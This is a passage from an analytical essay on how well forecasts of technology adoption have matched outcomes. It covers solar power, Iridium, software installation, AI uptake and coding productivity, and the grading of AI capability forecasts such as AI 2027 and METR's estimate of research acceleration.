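The IEA projections come from Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the commercial ones from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. BloombergNEF's forecasts were the most accurate. Those made in the first quarter of each year have averaged about 10% below the outcome since 2011, according to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts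 for solar, wind and batteries*. That error is small for one year, but random errors would not have been on the low side so consistently.

The IEA's main scenario is a conditional forecast, which assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced and add no others. Governments did add others, but that cannot be the whole explanation for the low solar forecasts, because pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the agency's most progressive scenarios were far too low.

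### Projections of solar cost

Researchers also underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheaper. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of a solar power system would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them with integrated assessment models, the combined models of the economy, energy and climate that governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

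Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, while a fall of 15% a year cuts it by 80%. The average projection therefore has a cost ratio of about 0.26, and even a projected fall of 6% a year would have a ratio of only 0.37. American reactors had cost ratios of 2 to 4.

The modelers knew that solar power gets cheaper with experience, and many had built this into their models through Wright's law, which assumes that cost falls by the same percentage with every doubling of total production. The energy supplied by solar panels has grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, a typical estimate for solar panels, it falls by about 11% a year.

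But in a model that uses Wright's law, cheaper panels lead people to install more, which makes panels cheaper still. To keep this growth believable, the modelers limited how fast anyone could install panels and set "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors, though they accept that installation speed probably does have limits.

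The modelers' allowances for friction were too large. A more idealized forecast, published in 2010, used Wright's law without such allowances and predicted the cost of solar power in 2020 far better than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models.

Way and colleagues also cite tests of a version of Wright's law that gives each forecast a range of uncertainty. The tests covered about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. But the method needs the amount produced as an input, so anyone using it still has to forecast adoption. It is also of little use for most technologies, because their costs have stayed roughly constant or, like those of nuclear power, have risen. Forecasters in 1960 could not have known that solar panels would keep getting cheaper while reactors would not.

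Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested such models against expert judgment in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared both sets of forecasts with the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear plants. The expert forecasts came from surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods still overestimated costs for five of the six, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

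Meng and colleagues attribute this mainly to new policies and market changes across the energy sector. The same changes affected several technologies, so the five underestimates of progress are not five independent pieces of evidence. The forecasts also covered no more than ten years, during which governments were unusually supportive of these technologies.

### Why Iridium failed

Mobile phones, the internet and solar panels might have grown because their unit costs fell, each purchase was small, users could decide for themselves whether to buy, and suppliers could expand the infrastructure piece by piece. Observers also credit prepaid service for the spread of mobile phones. The satellite phone company Iridium, which failed while ordinary mobile phones were booming, is a good test of these explanations.

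Iridium, founded by Motorola, spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites that let customers call from almost anywhere on Earth. It began service in November 1998 and expected about 500,000 subscribers by the end of 1999. When it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, it had about 20,000, for a level ratio of roughly 25. Investors bought the system in 2000 for about $25 million. Under its new owners, Iridium passed 500,000 subscribers around 2011, about 12 years later than forecast, though that count includes tracking devices and other machines.

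The difference isn't that people could buy these technologies in small amounts and on their own. An Iridium phone cost about $3,000, less than a handheld cellular phone in the mid-1980s, and a traveler could buy one without anyone's approval. Being able to buy this way removes some delays and probably helps explain why chatbots spread so quickly, but it doesn't make people want the product. Solar power also didn't spread through individual choices alone, since governments subsidized much of the early demand and utilities bought many of the panels.

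Falling costs explain more. Sheth and Sisodia described how cellular operators went from serving a few customers at high prices to serving many at low prices, while Iridium's calls still cost several dollars a minute. But costs fall partly because of growth, since suppliers learn by producing more. Iridium might have lowered its prices if it had attracted millions of customers, but its prices were too high to attract them.

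Competition from cellular phones probably hurt Iridium most. Motorola's engineers conceived the system in the late 1980s, when cellular service covered few places. By 1998 it covered most of the cities that business travelers visited, and cellular phones were smaller and cheaper than Iridium's and worked indoors, where Iridium's generally did not. Anyone who underestimated the spread of cellular networks would therefore have overestimated the demand for satellite phones.

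Prepaid service, which let people buy calling time in advance without a contract or a credit check, helped mobile phones spread in poorer countries. But it became popular only in the second half of the 1990s, and the United States already had more than 13 million mobile subscribers in 1993. American operators had made phones affordable mostly by subsidizing handsets. Competition also helped elsewhere, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, noted that in many countries mobile service was the first part of the telephone market to allow private owners and competitors.

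Cellular networks could also grow with demand, as Davis describes. An operator began with a few large cells, each with a radius of about 10 miles. As customers joined, it split these into smaller cells, with radii down to about a mile, and reused the same frequencies in each. AT&T's trial system in Chicago served 2,000 paying customers with ten cells. Iridium had to launch nearly its whole network before it could offer worldwide service, and much of its capacity was over oceans and deserts.

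Building in pieces limits the money lost to a wrong forecast, though it doesn't create demand. A cellular operator that expected 10,000 customers could stop adding cells if it got 500, or add more if it got 50,000. Iridium had spent its $5 billion before it learned how few people wanted its phones. Solar developers can adjust in the same way as cellular operators, which also helps keep their budgets accurate. Regulation could still delay a cellular network before it opened. AT&T gave the FCC a technical plan for cellular service in 1971, but the FCC did not approve commercial service until 1982. A forecaster in 1971 who ignored both regulation and the falling price of phones would have predicted too early a start and far too few customers.

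Fiber networks could also be built in stages, but companies still overbuilt them. Digging the trench was the expensive part and extra fiber cost little, so companies buried enough for decades of growth. Several competitors did this along the same routes, each expecting a large share of traffic that they believed was doubling every 100 days.

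## Software and the cost of putting it to use

Iridium had to launch satellites, and cellular operators had to build towers, before anyone could use their phones. A software company whose customers already own computers can skip most of this work. Writing the program may be expensive, but another copy costs almost nothing and reaches the buyer in minutes. Many people who expect rapid economic change from AI infer that people will use a new capability almost as soon as it exists.

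Cheap copies are not enough to support that inference, because someone also has to find a use for the software, fit it into existing work and decide how far to trust it. Consumers have adopted AI very quickly, but they still use it for only a small part of their work.

### How quickly people took up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. By February 2026 OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, twice as many as a year earlier, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* found that 64% of American adults had used AI in the month before its survey, which ended in early January 2026. Verasight, a polling company, calculated that AI had spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four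 times as fast as cell phones did in the 1990s.

These comparisons somewhat favor AI. A household in 1950 had to buy a television, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. *Lab vs. Life* relays a similar objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, that personal computers were expensive and their owners may have used them for more hours than people use AI. But free access on devices people already own is what the low-cost argument predicts, so ChatGPT's early growth supports that argument.

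The best data on how much people use AI come from a regular US survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The figures below, for adults aged 18 to 64, are from St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | Mid-2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
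| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the hours saved by the share of weekly users gives a rough saving per user of 5.7% of working time in 2024 and 5.6% in 2026, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. AI models improved greatly between those dates, but the average user reported saving no more time. Workers can only estimate what they save, and newer users may use AI less, which would hide gains among earlier users. Still, the saving per user should have risen if workers had put the models' new capabilities to use at once.

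The economists call adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but more than half of workers use it in fewer than 3% of job tasks. Workers who have used it for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that people need time to learn where it helps.

### Use by firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, so the later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every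 two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41% (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) used data on customers of the payments company Ramp and found that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a large bank equally, and most American firms are very small. Weighting by employment raised the share using AI around the end of 2025 from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper. Adoption can also rise quickly. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent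 used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports an increase of 17 percentage points in one year.

American businesses also forecast their own use of AI, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared those forecasts with the outcomes, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months. It grew by 14%, so the forecast share was about 1.1 times the actual share. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were, so firms were no longer overestimating adoption, at least six months ahead.

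Buying AI has so far changed little at most firms. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

### The cost of installing software

Companies have long bought software that was cheap to copy and then spent heavily to make it work. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from private firms and their clients. Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 of them. As in Flyvbjerg's larger database, the median project finished on budget, but a few extreme overruns raised the mean ratio of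 actual to estimated cost, here to 1.8. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

Above a cost ratio of 2, the results follow a Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Among projects that at least doubled their budgets, the share whose cost ratio exceeds *x* is approximately

(*x* / 2)^(−1.3).

About 41% of these projects therefore reached four times their budgets, and 12% reached ten times. A manager who expected overruns to follow a bell curve would consider a tenfold overrun practically impossible. Overruns beyond that point were even more common than the formula implies. The full record is probably worse, because the sample leaves out canceled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data.

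Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suggest that the overruns grow through connections between components. If a new payroll program sends dates in the wrong format, the accounting system may reject them, and fixing the accounting system may break a report that the tax department needs. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a power law, though this does not prove that chain reactions caused the actual overruns.

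A median ratio of 1.0 means managers usually knew what installation would cost and budgeted for it. These projects also included writing new software, so they were more trouble than installing a finished product would be.

### Hospital software

A survey found that only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic health record system in 2008, although vendors had been selling such systems for decades. Congress then offered hospitals and doctors incentive payments, which eventually exceeded $30 billion, and by 2015, 84% of hospitals had one. Even if the software had been free, hospitals would still have had to transfer old records, connect the system to laboratories and pharmacies, and retrain nurses and doctors while continuing to treat patients.

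Even a system that works elsewhere can be hard to install. In 2018 the US Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract for commercial health records software that many other hospitals already used, and planned to install it everywhere within ten years. The department paused the rollout in April 2023 after problems that included risks to patients. By then the software was running at five of its roughly 170 medical centers.

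Once hospitals have electronic records, vendors can add AI to them cheaply. Epic, the largest American vendor, offered a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Lab vs. Life* reports that the tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Because the tool was easy to distribute, doctors received it before anyone had established that it worked on their patients.

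In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than businesses overall. But its use within health care is very uneven. Bick, Blandin, Deming and a co-author found that 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61% one would predict from the kind of work they do. They cite privacy rules and the consequences of errors as reasons for such gaps.

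### From code to released software

Software developers should find AI easier to adopt than hospitals do, since they work on computers, understand the tools and can test the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product.

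The company reached its goal in the tenth month, for a timing ratio of about 0.8. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that developers later undid did not rise. The median pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found that output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once. Better AI could have caused that too, but the data can't separate its effect from other changes at the company. Output rose only about 12% when developers first used AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The gain was also concentrated in newer code,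 with adoption raising output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The rate of reverted code stayed flat, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common, but that rate would not reflect security holes or messy code that causes trouble years later. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got anything they wanted.

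Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of the work, closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all the AI tools they studied.

| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
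|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The best-known comparison, between 180% more commits and 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates the gap. The commit figure includes autonomous agents, which work on a task without supervision. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rose 140%, still far more than 30%.

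Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose code *C* and human effort *H* matter equally and both start at 1. With that elasticity, final output is

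*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles *C* and people work no more than before, *Y* rises by 21%, and even an infinite *C* would raise *Y* by only 26%. A forecaster who assumed that twice as much code meant twice as much software would greatly overestimate how fast output would grow. But this limit holds only if *H* stays fixed. If AI also doubled what each reviewer could handle, output would double too.

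Customers are another constraint. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new applications in the first three months after release. The extra applications may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for internal use, where AI could be saving money without producing anything for an app store.

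### What each use costs

A word processor runs on the customer's own computer, so its maker pays almost nothing when someone types another page. A large AI model usually runs in a data center, where specialized chips perform billions of calculations for every short piece of text it produces. Doubling the number of requests roughly doubles the computing required. The chips are expensive and become obsolete within a few years, and running and cooling them takes electricity.

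He and colleagues studied a company whose developers used AI heavily. In April 2026 it spent an average of $856 per developer on one coding tool, Claude Code, up from $42 the previous July. At 44.3 pull requests per developer, that was about $19 per pull request, compared with less than $2 nine months earlier, when the developers were giving the AI much less to do.

The cost of each additional pull request was higher, because developers would have written some pull requests without AI. If AI caused the whole increase of 23.1 a month, each extra one cost $37. If it caused only the 1.5-fold gain, each cost about $61. This is low compared with a programmer's wages, but unlike the cost of a copied program, it recurs. Checking can easily become the larger expense, since at $100 an hour, 12 minutes of a reviewer's time costs about as much as the $19 of AI spending per pull request.

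These costs also matter for predictions that companies will copy AI workers without limit. *Lab vs. Life* cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could someday make a million copies of AI equivalents of its star engineers. Copying the files would be easy, but running a million copies would cost about $10.3 billion a year even at the $856 a month that the software company spent per developer, and an AI that worked around the clock would probably cost far more. Falling prices would lower the bill, but Google would still need enough chips. A sudden jump in demand for AI would therefore require factories and construction that ordinary software does not need.

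### Can AI agents do the remaining work?

Software is easy to copy, so manufacturing and shipping don't delay its delivery to each customer. Customers still have to check it, integrate it, deal with liability and reorganize their work. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to a job, so that the employer would not have to redesign the job around it. Earlier technologies could not help with their own installation in this way.

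AI agents have made the most progress on checking. Within a year, automated review covered most code at the company studied by He and colleagues, without a rise in reverts. But some of that success may come from checking less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

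Integration is partly programming, so agents should make it cheaper. They can write the code that connects two databases or converts old records. But the savings may be small at hospitals and banks, because they depend on old systems and the gains in older code have been small. The people who know why those systems work as they do may never have written it down. Demirer made a similar distinction to Eastwood, saying that AI can relieve bottlenecks that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

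Even if agents become more capable, it may still be unclear who pays when something goes wrong. A hospital that lets an agent change prescriptions remains responsible for its patients and may reasonably want a person to approve each change, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the hospital's doctors. Vendors could accept the liability, or insurers could cover it once they have enough data to set a price. For now, few firms delegate that much. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies surveyed use AI or automated management tools, but only 2% fully automate decisions.

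Reorganization depends on managers as well as technology. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use in Europe and the United States is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use it. An AI agent could draft a plan for a smaller department, but the managers who would lose staff may not want to carry it out. New companies can avoid that conflict by organizing around AI from the start, much as new cotton mills adopted electric power sooner than old ones. If established firms are slow to change, the speed of adoption will depend on how quickly new ones take their customers.

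## Forecasts of AI progress

The most famous early forecasts of artificial intelligence expected it far too soon. Since about 2024, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. Their forecasts of AI use have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

### Simon, Hinton and the early record

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 40 years after the forecast, so the timing ratio is 4. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. They still cannot, so the ratio for that forecast is at least 3.

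In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts chose much the same dates as everyone else, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones. If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both expected human-level AI in about 20 years, most of them were probably not basing their predictions on how close it was.

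Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was making two forecasts, one about reading images and one about jobs.

The forecast about reading images was fairly accurate for narrow tasks. In 2020 Google researchers reported in Nature that their program had beaten all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. The forecast is harder to score for the full range of images a radiologist reads, because most tests cover one disease or one kind of scan.

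Hinton's forecast about jobs failed. American training programs offered a record number of places in radiology in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an August 2025 Knowable Magazine article that found AI had changed radiologists' work without eliminating it. Radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so hospitals would still need some of them even if AI read images perfectly. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

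### Slow errors since 2024

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Todd himself had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace.

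| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | At most 0.34 |
| Todd, August 2025: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | At most 0.43 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled-human hours | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 | At most 1 |
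| Superforecasters: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At most 0.9 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | 0.7 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most. He also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, more than four years after his forecast. They reached 94% in 13 months. If that is close enough to 97%, the timing ratio is at most 0.25. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

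The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The solution came 21 months after the survey, compared with a forecast of about 29 years, for a timing ratio of 0.06.

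Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A survey median can also make researchers' views look firmer than they are. In an earlier survey in the same series, conducted in 2023, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The two events are similar enough that a gap of 69 years suggests many researchers had no settled view.

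Todd blames much of his error on the trend he chose. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast a pace between the old and the new. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single change in the technology therefore caused many of these misses, so they are weaker evidence that forecasters are generally too cautious than the same number of independent misses would be.

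Forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted, around the start of 2025, the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had little professional experience, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Actual | Level ratio |
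|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 3.2 |

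This group forecast a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later forecast for the end of 2026, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure, from August 2024, was already out of date. Many of them also expected revenue to triple at most, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

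Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, a timing ratio of between 1 and 3. Some of their boldest forecasts are not due yet. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

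### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to score because it gives numbers and dates for many intermediate steps. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, a timing ratio of about 1.5. The result depended on how the predictions were weighted, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, gave 58 to 66%. The timing ratio could therefore be from 1.2 to 1.7. AI Futures Project preferred the category averages because it considered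 computing power less central to its forecast, although that choice made its record look worse.

Individual measures differed much more than these averages.

- Coding benchmarks: The scenario had SWE-bench scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%.
- Coding tasks: The length of task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model. They had published a graph with an error in it, and measured against that graph the pace was 0.66.
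- Money: OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.
- Research speedup: The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and progress toward that was well behind.

The shortfall in research speedup was partly due to a lower starting point. The authors had assumed that AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then ran a randomized trial and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, so a larger increase was needed to reach the predicted speedup. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project acknowledged that this arguably makes the scenario's score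 unfairly harsh.

Better data on research speedup have been hard to get. When METR tried to update its trial, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new results were unreliable and probably too low. People's own estimates may be too high. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), participants typically reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR's own staff gave lower figures than other participants.

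By July the authors put the overall pace at about 75%, and in August they gave a wider range of 70 to 90%. Some of the improvement was real, since revenue was growing very fast. By September, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. But the authors had also dropped some older predictions from the test, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had missed. They noted that the scenario had been wrong about China, where the government had not merged its leading AI projects.

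Meanwhile, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland kept revising their forecasts for an "automated coder", which they define as AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Their expected dates got later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030.

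### METR's estimate of acceleration

In November 2026, research speedup went from one of the scenario's weakest measures to one on which actual progress seemed to be ahead of the forecast. The evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR reached its estimate.

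METR began with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

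METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on which models and methods the analysts choose. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Models now score so high on many of the benchmarks that further progress is hard to measure.

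Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Earlier in the year, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, might explain Mythos. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

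Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that statement. Both estimates use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

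The share caused by AI is easier to dispute than the acceleration itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who work faster need more computing power for their experiments, so Anthropic had good reason to supply it. This is separate from the computing power that trains the final model. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

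*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor, by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. If both double, progress doubles. If only labor doubles, progress rises by 46%. On this view, AI's direct contribution is less than half of the acceleration.

AI may still have caused the rest indirectly, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for a forecast, because progress will speed up less if the company cannot keep expanding its computing power at the same rate.

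### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate about 1.7-fold.

They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A speedup of 1.7 can be ahead of the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 because the scenario's figure is for software research alone, while 1.7 is for AI progress as a whole, some of which comes from using more computing power. Suppose software research and growth in computing power had each contributed half of progress at the old rate, and AI sped up only the research. Research would then have to go 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7.

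The result surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. In August they had been somewhat encouraged that three different methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. That agreement did not rule out a shared mistake, and the authors had not reached a firm conclusion about what theirs was.

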